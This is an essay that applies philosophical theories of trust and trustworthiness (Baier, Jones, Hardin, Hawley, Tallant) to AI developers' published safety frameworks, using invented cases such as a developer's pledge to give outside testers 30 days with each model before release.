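# Applying three-place accounts of trust to AI developers' safety commitments

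## What does it mean to trust someone in one matter but not another?

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have publicly pledged to take safety measures, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities or holding it back if the tests go badly. Whether to trust those pledges depends partly on the companies and partly on what trust is. Moral philosophers wrote surprisingly little about trust until Annette Baier criticized this neglect in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986).

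Most philosophers who have written about trust think that it is usually trust in some particular matter. The question "Do you trust this company?" has no good answer until someone specifies what for. If a developer has a skilled testing team and a long run of published results, one might well trust it to test its next model. It doesn't follow that one should trust it to delay a profitable release because of what the tests showed, which takes a different sort of resolve and costs much more.

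The truster is the party who trusts, the trustee is the party trusted, and a domain is an area of conduct, such as testing. The theories start from trust between individual people. Carolyn McLeod notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* that most philosophers would accept talk of trusting groups or institutions only so far as such trust shares the important features of trust between people. Baier and the philosophers who followed her were not writing about AI developers, so every example involving a developer is an extrapolation from their work. Some philosophers doubt that one can trust a company at all.

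### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to plan on its happening, for whatever reason it happens. A camper relies on a tent to keep the rain out. If it leaks, the camper may be angry, but the tent has not betrayed anyone. People can rely on each other in the same way. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. By contrast, Baier says, those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

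Later writers mostly dropped the middle option, being let down, and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal, a tendency that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* traces to a misreading of Baier. The middle option seems worth keeping. A developer that publishes a promised test report a week late has perhaps let people down, but "betrayal" is too strong a word.

Baier argues that trust differs from reliance because the truster depends on the other's good will. She imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go must still buy there, and they can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard the shelves. They may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as he can have that without giving up profit. Her qualification also applies to AI developers. Testing often serves a company's interests, since a model that misbehaves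 embarrasses its maker and drives off customers, so a person who confidently expects the tests to happen may be relying only on the company's commercial sense. Delay costs money, so the expectation that a developer will accept that cost has to rest on something else.

Not everyone agrees that good will is what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Katherine Hawley, for one, says it is a commitment. But on most accounts trust includes a willingness to be vulnerable, which makes it hard to combine with inspection. McLeod observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, past some threshold, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one trusts them. The threshold is hard to place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the case of a parent who lends a teenager the car. Buying extra insurance doesn't reduce the parent's trust,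 but following the teenager in a second car would. By the same reasoning, a government could prepare for an AI accident and still trust developers to try to prevent one, though a permanent inspector in every laboratory would suggest that it no longer trusted them to do so.

Karen Jones, in her draft paper *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, says that to count on someone is to build into one's plans an expectation that leaves one worse off if it proves false. Plenty of people merely expect developers to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but a health ministry that puts off its own precautions because of that expectation is counting on them. Jones adds that a person sometimes has no choice but to count on an outcome, even with grave doubts about it. A good part of the public is probably in that position with AI developers.

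### Two places or three

Philosophers write trust down in several forms:

- A trusts B.
- A trusts B to do X.
- A trusts B in domain D.

"A trusts B" has two places to fill in, while "A trusts B to do X" has three. Most philosophers start from the three-place form, and Baier's reason for using her version, "A trusts B with valued thing C", helps explain why. Nobody can look after everything they care about, so people have to let others come close enough to help, which is also close enough to do harm. It therefore makes sense to ask exactly what is within the other person's reach. The third place also explains how a trustee can fail by doing too much. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. The babysitter means well but is still untrustworthy as a babysitter. Baier admits that the three-place form will distort some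 cases, but thinks it helps more than it hinders.

Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues that trust is at root an attitude towards a person, "A trusts B", or even a general disposition, "A is trusting", rather than the three-place "A trusts B to do X". He says the two-place form can't be shorthand for a list of tasks, because nobody trusts a friend to do everything and no fixed shorter list will do either. If A trusts B, there must be something A trusts B to do, but A can trust B to do one thing without trusting B more generally. Three-place accounts also seem to require that the truster can imagine how their dependence looks to the trusted person, or work out what that person has committed to, yet an infant trusts its mother and can do neither.

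Faulkner also describes a case in which someone set on a disastrous plan asks to borrow a car, and the owner, seeing where the plan will lead, refuses. The owner has not done what the other person trusted him to do, but he has done the trustworthy thing. Faulkner concludes that we can't define trustworthiness by the task the truster had in mind.

Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton reach a similar view by comparing trust with love and friendship. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they say that hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as "Antony loves Cleopatra for her ___". Defenders of the three-place account can reply that trust isn't like love in this respect.

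*No Trust is Hybrid* (Noonan, 2021) gives a fuller reply. Faulkner's argument depends on the claim that "A trusts B to do X" reports an action, A's relying on B, as well as an attitude, and so can't be the basic notion. Noonan describes a host whose friend Tom offers to bring the drinks to a party. The host doesn't need him to and accepts only to spare his feelings, so he isn't relying on Tom. But he does trust Tom to bring the drinks, and will be disappointed in him if none arrive. If three-place trust is an attitude, as general trust is, Noonan sees no obstacle to defining general trust in terms of it. To trust one's son is to trust him to do a significant range of things, and the context determines which. In the car keys case, Noonan says that a father's commitments to his son include not giving him the means of getting hurt. He says that the infant trusts its mother as a dog trusts its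 master to feed it, meaning that it expects her to act in a certain way.

The last of these is the least convincing, since it defends the theory by denying that babies trust in the full sense. Whether it succeeds matters little for safety pledges, because people's relations with AI developers are not much like an infant's with its mother.

In *Trust within Limits* (2018), Jason D'Cruz argues against both camps that "X trusts Y in domain D" is the basic notion, partly because trusting wisely means distinguishing finely between one area and another. This form also looks like the best fit for pledges. Trusting a developer to do a specific thing works for a narrow promise, such as publishing a report by a certain date. But outsiders can rarely say in advance which tests a developer ought to run on a model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to trust its judgement in the whole area of testing.

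The two-place view is still partly right, because distrust is harder to confine to one domain than trust is. D'Cruz points out in *Trust and Distrust* that trust stays within a domain fairly easily, while distrust tends to spread. If I distrust your offer to rewire my house because I suspect you don't know the limits of your competence, I will also think twice about letting you do the plumbing. If I decide that you don't care what happens to me, the distrust spreads much further. People might therefore still trust a developer on testing after it bungled its security, but they probably should not if it had been indifferent to security. D'Cruz also insists on a state between trust and distrust, and says he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues on financial planning. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about how a developer guards its models can say "I don't trust them on that" without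 accusing the developer of anything.

### Jones's three places

In Jones's account, the three places are truster, trustee and domain. B is trustworthy with respect to A in domain D if B is competent in D and would treat the fact that A is counting on it as a compelling reason to act. This could be written as T(A, B, D). The reason is a condition on how B responds rather than a fourth place, because it is the same in every case. If it could vary, a trustee that acted out of fear or for profit could count as trustworthy, which Jones wants to rule out.

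The truster's place is easy to overlook. Jones criticises the sociologist Diego Gambetta for a theory on which a person is trustworthy if they are likely enough to do something useful to us, or at least harmless. She says this theory leaves out the truster and describes only a relation between a person and a deed. That omission would matter for developers. Suppose a company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) because its investors count on it to, and would disregard anyone else who counted on it to do so. The company is then trustworthy towards its investors in the domain of security, but it is only reliable towards the public, and only while the public and the investors want the same thing.

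### Fitting trust and warranted trust

Trust can go right in two ways. Jones compares it with fear, which is a fitting response to what is dangerous, whether or not the frightened person has any evidence of danger. Trust is fitting when the trustee really is trustworthy. It is warranted when the truster has good grounds for it, which usually means evidence. (McLeod's terms are "well-grounded" for the first and "justified" for the second, with "warranted" covering both.)

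Trust can be fitting without being warranted, or the reverse. Someone who trusts a developer because its chief executive seems pleasant in interviews may happen to be right, in which case the trust is fitting but unwarranted. Someone who has read years of honest test reports may still trust the company after it has quietly begun to cut corners, and that trust is warranted for now but not fitting.

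People sometimes trust someone in order to change them. Parents leave teenagers in charge of the house, half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make them more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and they disagree about whether it is justified. Russell Hardin held that only evidence of trustworthiness can make trust rational. Jones holds that trust in an untrustworthy person doesn't fit, but leaves open that it might be justified if it had a good chance of making them trustworthy. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, distinguishes the considerations that show trust to be useful from the reasons for which a person trusts, so that trusting someone because it would be useful falls short of full trust. A government that accepts voluntary pledges in place of a law, hoping that companies will grow into them, seems to be doing something similar. Whether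 that is sensible depends on how companies respond to being trusted and how much damage would follow if they broke their pledges.

### The developers and their pledges

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023, many of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out how they will test models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will apply at stated capability levels. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

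Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The developer picks a danger, describes a level of ability at which a model would make it seriously worse, and tests for that level. If a model reaches it, the developer commits to a stated response, such as tighter security for the weights or limits on what users can get from the model. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR surveyed, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had two levels. A model at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needed them even during development.

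The frameworks did not all cover the same ground. METR's count for the twelve, some of which have changed since, was as follows.

| What the policy covers | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Securing model weights | 11 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
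| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. Magic and NVIDIA had conditions for halting development but none for halting a release, and Cohere had neither. Anyone assessing whether a developer has kept a commitment to delay would first need to check that it made one.

A company chooses to make a voluntary pledge and can reword it without anyone else's agreement, but it can't rewrite a legal duty set by a legislature. In practice the two now overlap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, but leaves the developer to describe its own thresholds. Companies choose whether to sign the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, but those that sign undertake, as METR quotes the code, to define measurable tiers of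 risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

Where a statute applies, the public can rely on a developer's fear of penalties, much as shoppers in Baier's example could rely on a would-be poisoner's fear of the security guards. Such reliance may be worth more than trust. But a developer that writes the framework it must obey still decides how strict to make it, and fear of penalties for breaking the framework gives it no reason to make it strict.

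## What must be true of a developer for it to be trustworthy in a domain?

Imagine a developer whose only pledge is to give outside testers each new model for 30 days before releasing it. Three parties make plans based on what they expect the developer to do. Members of the public use its models without checking them because they expect someone independent to have checked first. A government tester who examines models for dangerous abilities hires staff for a 30-day job. An investor has lent the company money, expecting the next model to go on sale on 1 June.

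Jones calls her two conditions, competence and the right response to being counted on, basic trustworthiness. Her published 2012 definition requires B to take A's dependence as "a compelling reason for acting as counted on". Alfano and Huijts quote this version in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance* and build on it to discuss technology companies and the public bodies that oversee them. The words "as counted on" improve on her draft, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, which has only "a compelling reason for action". A developer that cut the tests short and then felt compelled to apologize to the testers would be treating their dependence as a reason to act, but not as a reason to do what they were counting on it to do.

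The definition concerns what B would do if A counted on B, so a developer can be trustworthy towards a tester who has not yet made any plans that depend on the developer.

### Competence and recognition

To keep the 30-day pledge, the company has to finish its models early enough, give outsiders access that works, and understand their findings well enough to act on them. Good intentions don't make up for failing at any of these, so a developer whose testing system crashes every other day isn't trustworthy in the domain of outside testing, however much it regrets the crashes. Jones also thinks that even basic trustworthiness must extend beyond one specific action, which is why she prefers domains to single actions, so handing over a password for 30 days wouldn't be enough by itself.

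The condition about reasons also requires B to be able to tell that A is counting on it, and roughly what for, because B can't respond to dependence it hasn't noticed. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* says that some people fail to notice when others depend on them and so let them down, while others see dependence where there is none and become meddlesome. A developer would be meddlesome if it took the testers' arrival as a plea for guidance and rewrote their report to help them.

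What people count on is also often vague. The government tester is counting on 30 days with the model that the company will sell, and on somebody answering questions about it. The company's lawyers may think the tester is counting only on the 30 days. Jones says that understanding such things usually takes social knowledge, and that it can be hard to be trustworthy toward someone from a radically different culture. The cultures of a software company and a government office may sometimes differ that much. The company will find it even harder to tell what the public is counting on, since most people have never heard of the pledge.

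### Compelling reasons and excuses

To take something as a reason, in Jones's sense, is to give it a justifying role in deciding what to do. It may count for an action or against one, or it may cancel the force of some other consideration. This is a point about psychology. People can treat as a reason something that is no reason at all, and Jones stays officially neutral on whether "she is counting on me" really is one. (Her own view is that sometimes it is and sometimes it isn't.)

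People can be trustworthy without thinking about who is counting on them. Most trustworthy conduct is routine, and that thought occurs to people only when some temptation threatens the routine. A company's routine might be a release checklist that includes outside testing. Completing the testing when everything is on schedule shows little about whether the company is trustworthy. Its response when a launch is late and someone proposes skipping the testing shows more. Whether a company itself can have reasons, or only the people in it can, is a separate question.

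A compelling reason is hard to outweigh but not impossible, so a trustworthy agent will sometimes have an excuse for failing to deliver. Jones allows two kinds of excuse. In the first, something prevents a competent agent from succeeding without casting doubt on its competence, as when a fire at the data centre ends the tests on day 20. In the second, abnormal circumstances produce an even more compelling reason, as when criminals have begun to exploit a flaw in the old model and the only remedy is to replace it with the new one after 18 days of testing. A rival's launch is neither kind of excuse, because competition is normal in the industry and a 30-day pledge that holds only in its absence isn't worth much.

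Suppose the developer insists that the flaw couldn't wait, while its critics say that the flaw was minor and the launch was lucrative. Jones accepts that people will dispute such verdicts, because what counts as treating a reason as compelling is vague. Observers can condemn someone who had a good excuse, and an untrustworthy agent can excuse itself by claiming that it had more pressing reasons. She thinks we should expect this and that it is no objection to her account. That seems right, but it gives a company a lot of room to make excuses, since the company usually knows much more than its critics about how urgent its reasons were. A single excuse is weak evidence either way, but a developer that has found something more pressing than outside testing at five releases in a row presumably doesn't find outside testing very compelling.

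Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, argues that every existing theory of trustworthiness, including Jones's, leaves open an important question about what a trustee should do in circumstances the truster didn't foresee. In his example, you agree to mind your friends' baby for two hours, and warn them that you have to catch a train to a meeting in London half an hour after that. They don't come back. Should you miss your meeting, leave the baby with a neighbour you barely know, or take her with you? No set of instructions could cover every such case. Shemmer rejects the views that anything goes, that you should complete the task as best you can, that you should do whatever morality requires, and that you should do whatever is best for the truster's well-being. He defends a version of a fifth view, that you should do what the truster would have wanted you to do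 to achieve their aim if they had anticipated the situation.

The 30-day pledge has a gap of this sort. Suppose that on day 25 the testers discover that the model gives real help with something dangerous, and the developer retrains it with five days left. A developer that just completes the task as best it can will give the testers the retrained model for those five days and then release it. But the testers' aim was to find dangers before release, and if they had foreseen the retraining, they would surely have wanted enough time to examine the new version. On Shemmer's principle, the developer should delay the release. Shemmer stipulates that the trustee can't contact the truster to ask, but here the developer can ask the testers.

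### Why the motive matters

All this may seem too elaborate. The government tester mainly needs to know whether the model will arrive and stay for 30 days, and Gambetta's theory, which treats trustworthiness as a matter of probability, fits that need. In the passage that *From Trust to Trustworthiness* quotes, Gambetta defines trust as A's estimate, made before A can monitor B, of how likely B is to perform an action that affects what A does.

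Jones objects that Gambetta's account allows any motive, whether fear, habit, vanity or kindness. The agents it counts as trustworthy therefore have nothing in common except that they are likely to do the thing in question. If calling a developer trustworthy only means that it was likely to send the model, then its trustworthiness doesn't explain why the model arrived. Nobody can work out how to make developers more trustworthy in general either, because there is no one thing to encourage.

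Jones's own proposal starts from why we need the concept of trustworthiness. Human beings are limited, depend on each other, and can reflect on each other's plans. Farmers can build an embankment against a river, but the river can't take their plans into account. A dog can anticipate what another dog will do. A human being can also notice that someone else's plan rests on an assumption about what he or she will do, and can treat that as a reason. Share traders anticipate each other in complicated ways, but no trader holds on to a falling share to avoid letting the others down. "Reliability" is an adequate word for rivers and traders. Jones thinks we need "trustworthiness" for agents who respond to the fact that someone depends on them, because we want to encourage this response, as parents do when they tell a child that people are counting on her.

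I don't think this refutes Gambetta altogether.

A tester scheduling staff can sensibly use the probability that a developer will keep its pledge without caring why it would. Jones also overstates her case when she says there could be no theory of how to promote trustworthiness in Gambetta's sense, since fines and publicity would both promote it in some companies. But the tester can't tell from the probability alone when it will change. If the developer has kept its pledge through six releases because one large customer insisted, its record is a good guide until that customer leaves. Gambetta could treat the motive as evidence about the probability, but then most of the explanation would come from the motive.

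Jones allows the trustworthy to have different motives, though not just any motive. She once held, like Baier, that they must have goodwill. She later decided that goodwill was too narrow if it meant friendly feelings, and an empty catch-all if it also covered honesty, conscientiousness and the rest. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she therefore separates the reason on which someone acts from the background facts that explain why they treat it as a reason, which she calls reason-enabling conditions. In an example she adapts from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a college admissions committee agrees to count family ties to the college in an applicant's favour. The members all act on the same reason, but one wants the donations, another thinks the college has implicitly promised this to its alumni, and another just wants the committee to be able to deliberate together.

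One manager might hold back a release because she cares about the people who will use the model, and another because he is conscientious about his job. Both can be responding to the fact that people are counting on the company. Some conditions, however, disable a reason. For example, an official who distributes famine relief sets aside the thought "she's my daughter". A company that trained its managers to consider only the return to shareholders would disable the reason Jones cares about, which is that people are counting on the company, even if the managers were kind at home.

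### Fear, profit and esteem

A frightened developer may follow the government tester's expectations very closely. Jones argues that it is responding to the prospect of retaliation, and that the expectations only signal when retaliation is likely. To show this, she considers a case where the fear remains but there is no prospect of punishment, as when a developer still dreads the regulator but knows that nobody will ever check a particular release. If it was acting only from fear, it will drop the tests for that release, although the tester is counting on them as much as before. She allows for mixed cases, such as a father who is both stern and revered.

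Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, agrees that it is pointless to speak of trust when someone does our bidding at gunpoint, but his reason is that we then run hardly any risk. He thinks trust usually rests on what he calls encapsulated interest. A party that values an ongoing relationship enough to want it to continue has an interest of its own in taking the other party's interests into account. The developer and the government tester might have such a relationship. The tester warns the company about embarrassing flaws, the company gives the tester early access, and both would like this to go on.

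Jones replies with Hardin's own example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer lends army funds to a merchant called Trifonov, and both profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money and denies they ever had an arrangement. Jones concludes that Trifonov had never treated the officer's dependence as a reason, only as a marker for his own gain.

Hardin has a good answer to this, because his theory predicts what Trifonov did. Once the posting was over, Trifonov had nothing to gain from the relationship, so the officer no longer had grounds to trust him. Hardin warns of similar "endgame effects" on the Internet, where a partner can disappear at any moment. His actual disagreement with Jones is about the years when Trifonov still profited from the relationship. Trifonov was trustworthy in those years by Hardin's standard, but he never was by Jones's. Hardin's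 usage works well enough for people who can foresee the end of a relationship. The officer apparently couldn't, so it would have helped him to have a word for what Trifonov lacked.

Hardin can also say that "interest" doesn't just mean profit. Cook explains in *Trust in Society* that, on Hardin's account, B may take A's interests into account because B identifies closely with A and values A's welfare, as a mother does with her child. The account excludes only acts that someone does purely because they are right. A mother keeps caring for her child even when it brings her no profit, so on this reading many of the people whom Jones counts as trustworthy would also meet Hardin's standard. This reading helps less with companies, since few developers identify that closely with the public.

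Hardin wouldn't expect much trust between a company and the public, because nobody can have vast numbers of relationships of the kind he describes. He says that trust isn't an issue in his dealings with shops. He wants them to be competent, which includes understanding that they need customers to come back. He cites John Wanamaker, who owned a department store in Philadelphia when nearly all sellers left buyers to bear the risk of a bad purchase. Wanamaker advertised a full refund on anything, no questions asked, because he saw that this would attract customers. A 30-day pledge might work the same way as long as safety attracts customers. But a shopper who asks for a refund finds out at once whether the store will pay, while the public can't see how well the testing went. A model may also harm people who were never the developer's customers.

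Jones's account at least allows that a developer can be trustworthy towards such people. It doesn't require shared values or an ongoing relationship, and sometimes the fact that someone is counting on you is enough. Hardin accepts that moral commitment and good character can also ground trust, but thinks that encapsulated interest is far more common. He may well be right about how common it is, but that would not make Trifonov any more trustworthy.

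A desire for esteem looks more promising than a desire for profit. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, says that to trust people, in the full sense, is to show them that one is relying on them and to expect that this will give them more reason to prove reliable. The expectation may rest on a belief that they are trustworthy, on a belief that they want to be well thought of and will respond to the good opinion that an act of trust communicates, or on both. In a note on Pettit's earlier work, Jones objects that love of esteem ties an agent only loosely to what people are counting on, because the agent can easily win esteem without doing it. The newspapers might praise the developer for its 30 days of testing when only the testers know that they had an outdated version of the model. A developer that wanted praise would have good reason to provide the 30 days but little reason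 to supply the right model.

Pettit can reply that he lists trustworthiness and love of esteem as separate grounds for trust, so he need only claim that it can be sensible to trust people who want esteem, not that they are trustworthy. A company can be trustworthy and also want esteem. Alfano and Huijts go further and count concern for reputation among the motives that can make someone responsive to another's dependence. If they mean that this concern sustains the response on each occasion, their claim is hard to reconcile with what Jones says about fear and profit. It is more plausible as a claim about how the response begins. A company might start outside testing to impress journalists, hire people who take the testers seriously, and eventually keep its pledge even when journalists aren't watching.

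### Removing the threat or the profit

Jones's arguments about fear and self-interest suggest testing whether an agent would still act if the threat or the profit were removed, but the agent's character and the truster's dependence stayed the same. This test is much easier to apply to an invented company than to a real one that has delayed a release.

The test takes away what a frightened agent hopes to avoid or a greedy one hopes to get, but leaves the agent's fear, greed or compassion in place. A compassionate person goes on helping because someone still needs help, while a frightened person has no further reason to. A test that took away compassion itself would be unfair, because a compassionate person might then stop helping too, and that wouldn't show that he had been helping for the wrong reason.

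The test does not require pure motives either. A developer may profit from outside testing and fear the regulator, yet still pass if people's dependence on it would have been enough to motivate the testing. A compelling reason can be outweighed, so a developer that would cut the tests short only to avoid bankruptcy might still be trustworthy.

However, an agent can pass the test without being moved by anyone's dependence. Jones's example is Kant, whose neighbours told the time by his habits. She thinks Kant probably was trustworthy about this, since he was obliging and would have cared that they were relying on him. But until he knew they were, his punctuality didn't express any such concern. Similarly, a developer might let outsiders test for 30 days because its chief scientist loves data, even with no threat, no profit and nobody counting on it. So we should also change what people are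 counting on, and see whether the developer's conduct changes in response. If the testers explained that they needed the month after the company had fitted its safety filters, and the company still gave them the month before fitting them, it would be following its own habits.

### When trusters conflict

Since trustworthiness is always towards someone, the imagined developer has to meet each condition three times over.

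| | The public | The government tester | The investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is counting on the developer to | keep a model off the market until outsiders have examined it | supply the model it will sell, for 30 days | launch on 1 June |
| Competence this takes | understanding the findings and fixing the faults | giving outsiders secure access that works | finishing on schedule |
| Can the developer recognise it? | With difficulty, as most of the public is silent | Yes, the tester sends requirements in writing | Yes, the investor telephones |
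| Would it still act if | a shortened test would never come to light? | the tester had no legal powers? | the investor had no more money to lend and no right to sue? |

The investor's column is the easiest to misread, because a company that never misses a launch date may still not be trustworthy towards the people who finance it. They can often withdraw their money or sue, so the company may be punctual only to avoid this, much as Trifonov repaid his loans only while he expected more.

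Now suppose that training overruns and the tester doesn't receive the finished model until 12 May. Thirty days of testing will then end on 11 June. If the developer launches on 1 June, the tester gets only 20 days, and if it waits, it lets down the investor. It has little excuse to offer either of them, because it is normal for software projects to run late.

On Jones's account, being trustworthy towards some people can require letting down others who are counting on you. A spy in the command of a genocidal army, for example, has to let down the commanders who count on him if he is to be trustworthy towards the people fighting them. Honesty, by contrast, can't sensibly be said to require a lie, even when justice does. Jones concludes that trustworthiness isn't a virtue, because its characteristic reason for acting comes from other people's expectations, which can conflict.

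The developer's conflict is milder than the spy's at first, since finishing the tests earlier would have satisfied everyone. It gets worse if the testers find something on day 19 that will take months to fix. The public is then counting on the developer to keep the model off the market while the investor is counting on it to start selling.

Jones's definition doesn't settle whom the developer should let down. A danger to the public matters more than a late return on a loan, but that is a judgement about harm, not trustworthiness. The developer could launch on 1 June out of concern for the investor and be trustworthy, in Jones's sense, towards the investor. A company that calls itself trustworthy therefore says little unless it specifies towards whom. Alfano and Huijts define a "global" version of trustworthiness, which covers an agent's disposition towards people in general. They make it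 a matter of degree because nobody could be trustworthy towards everyone.

The developer could have avoided some of this trouble by being clearer about what it could be counted on for. It lacked a further quality, which Jones calls rich trustworthiness. In the 2012 definition, B is richly trustworthy with respect to A if B is willing and able to signal reliably to A the domains in which B is competent and would respond to A's dependence, and at least some such domains exist. The last condition rules out someone who honestly warns everybody not to count on them for anything. Rich trustworthiness also requires an accurate view of one's own competence. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* adds that when someone trusts richly trustworthy people for something they won't deliver, they point out the mistake and invite that person to withdraw the trust.

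By that standard, before taking the money, the developer should have told the investor that the launch would come 30 days after the testers received the finished model, whenever that was. Instead it let the investor plan around 1 June. Jones observes that people are always signalling what others can count on them for, whether they like it or not. Outsiders still have to work out which signals to believe.

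Writing that condition into the loan would also weaken the temptation to cut the tests short. Jones thinks ordinary people are "almost trustworthy" in a great many domains because they recognize others' dependence on them as a reason to act, but give it too little weight against the other things they care about. She says reducing the conflict of interest can be enough to make them trustworthy. A fine for short tests might also produce 30 days of testing, but the developer could then be acting from fear alone. A loan with no fixed launch date would instead reduce the pressure that competes with its concern for the public. It is less clear whether the new loan would make the developer trustworthy, as Jones suggests, or just lucky. The developer would give the public's dependence the same weight as before, so it might cut the tests short if its next loan set a launch date.

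## When is a broken pledge a betrayal?

A developer might break a pledge because keeping it would hurt the people who rely on it, or because a rival has launched early. It might also keep a pledge in a way that helps nobody. Jones would judge each case by how the developer responds to people's dependence on it. The philosophers Katherine Hawley and Edward Hinchman would look first at what the developer has led people to expect. Hawley thinks that trust is about commitments, and Hinchman thinks that it is clearest when someone accepts an invitation to rely on another person. Neither was writing about AI companies, so the developers in this section are invented.

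### Commitments

Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, and you eat what she leaves. You rely on her for lunch, but she doesn't betray you if she brings less one day. Now suppose that you regularly eat together, she tells you what she plans to bring tomorrow, and you say you are looking forward to it. If she turns up with nothing, you might reasonably expect an apology. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley says this is because your colleague has now made something like a commitment.

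For Hawley, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Lewendon-Evans, in a review of her book *How To Be Trustworthy*, stresses that a commitment in this sense is not a state of mind. If you accept an invitation to a party, you are still committed to going even if you later can't be bothered to leave the house. Commitments can also be implicit, and arise from social conventions or from what people have come to expect of each other.

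Often there is no commitment, and then neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, quotes Hawley's example of two armed strangers who meet in the Wild West desert, where everyone knows that anything goes. Neither has undertaken to let the other live, so a stranger who shoots has many vices but is not untrustworthy. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives a milder case. If I trust a colleague to remind me when a meeting is, and feel cross when she doesn't, the fault is mine, because she had no obligation to do so. *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, a summary from her university, adds the example of a doctor who suggests a treatment other than opioids. The patient has no grounds for distrust, because the doctor had no commitment to prescribe them.

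On Hawley's account, anyone who distrusts Cohere to halt a dangerous model has to identify a commitment to do so. Cohere's policy set no conditions for halting when METR surveyed it, so the commitment would have to come from somewhere else. It might come from Cohere's role, because Hawley lets roles confer commitments, and one could argue that anyone who builds a dangerous technology takes on certain duties. But if the role supplies every commitment that the critics want, the account no longer separates fair complaints from unfair ones.

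Hawley prefers commitments to motives mainly because motives don't explain distrust. She imagines a deeply honourable person who campaigns to have her imprisoned for her heinous crimes. This person wishes her ill and certainly won't help her, but is open about it, so Hawley need not distrust them. But someone who lies and cheats to get ahead deserves distrust even if they bear nobody ill will. Similarly, a developer that openly lobbies against a safety law may be a nuisance to the law's supporters without giving them reason to distrust the developer. Jones no longer requires goodwill, so the argument is less of a threat to her current account. However, a company that would disregard people's dependence on it fails her definition whether or not it led them to depend on it, while Hawley can distinguish the two cases.

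### Promising too much

Hawley's *How to be trustworthy* (2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. People can do this by keeping a commitment or by not making it. Hawley therefore thinks competence and sincerity matter when people take on a commitment as well as when they carry it out.

This makes over-promising a fault in itself. Hawley describes a terribly nice person who can't say no and so misses deadlines, and another who overestimates what he can do. Both are untrustworthy without being dishonest. She suspects that many of us are untrustworthy in this way much more often than we are deliberately dishonest, and offers her own unanswered emails as evidence.

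A developer might sincerely pledge to publish a full safety report with every model, even though it plans to release eight models a year and employs two people to write the reports. Its mistake is making that pledge, because a competent company would have known that it would later fail to publish some of the reports. The developer could have been trustworthy with the same two employees if it had promised less.

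The opposite fault is over-caution. Some people offer only to *try* to meet a deadline, and never volunteer in case they get something wrong. Hawley calls this "incredibly annoying". *How to be Trustworthy* (2019), the University of St Andrews' notice of her book, says that people who take on too few commitments can become bad friends, colleagues, parents or citizens. A developer that says only that it "will consider" delaying a dangerous model has committed to very little that it could fail to do. Because a company that makes no commitments cannot fail to fulfill them, Hawley has to criticize such caution by some other standard, such as good citizenship.

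### What ought to happen

Tallant objects to Hawley's definitions because people can trust without relying. For example, Hilary considers buying a Christmas present from an online shop that promises to deliver in time. She knows the staff and is sure they will, but she buys it from a local store because it's cheaper there and she likes to support local companies. She believes the online shop has a commitment to deliver in time, but she doesn't rely on it to do so. By Hawley's definition, she therefore distrusts the shop, which is plainly wrong.

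Tallant first proposed a small repair. To distrust someone, you must hold back from relying on them *because* you have doubts about doing so, and you can trust someone you don't rely on if you believe that you could. This seems right, since a hospital that buys a cheaper model from a rival need not distrust the developer it turned down. Kelsall's *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) goes further and removes reliance from the account altogether.

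Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, later gave up commitment too, because of three further cases.

- Elizabeth has ordered food for an important work dinner. A friend then texts her that the delivery company is well-meaning but hopeless. It is too late to make other plans, so she goes on relying on a commitment that she now expects the company to miss. By Hawley's definition she still trusts it.
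- Alice, a detective, learns that a blackmailer has made Smith agree to rob a shop, and plans a sting around the robbery. At the last minute Smith refuses to go through with it. Alice was relying on his commitment, but he has hardly betrayed her.
- Ash, the weakest of eight finalists in a race, tells an interviewer that he is there to win. Mark, who is nearly broke, bets everything he has on Ash because the odds are so long. Mark is relying on Ash's commitment to winning, but he doesn't trust him to win.

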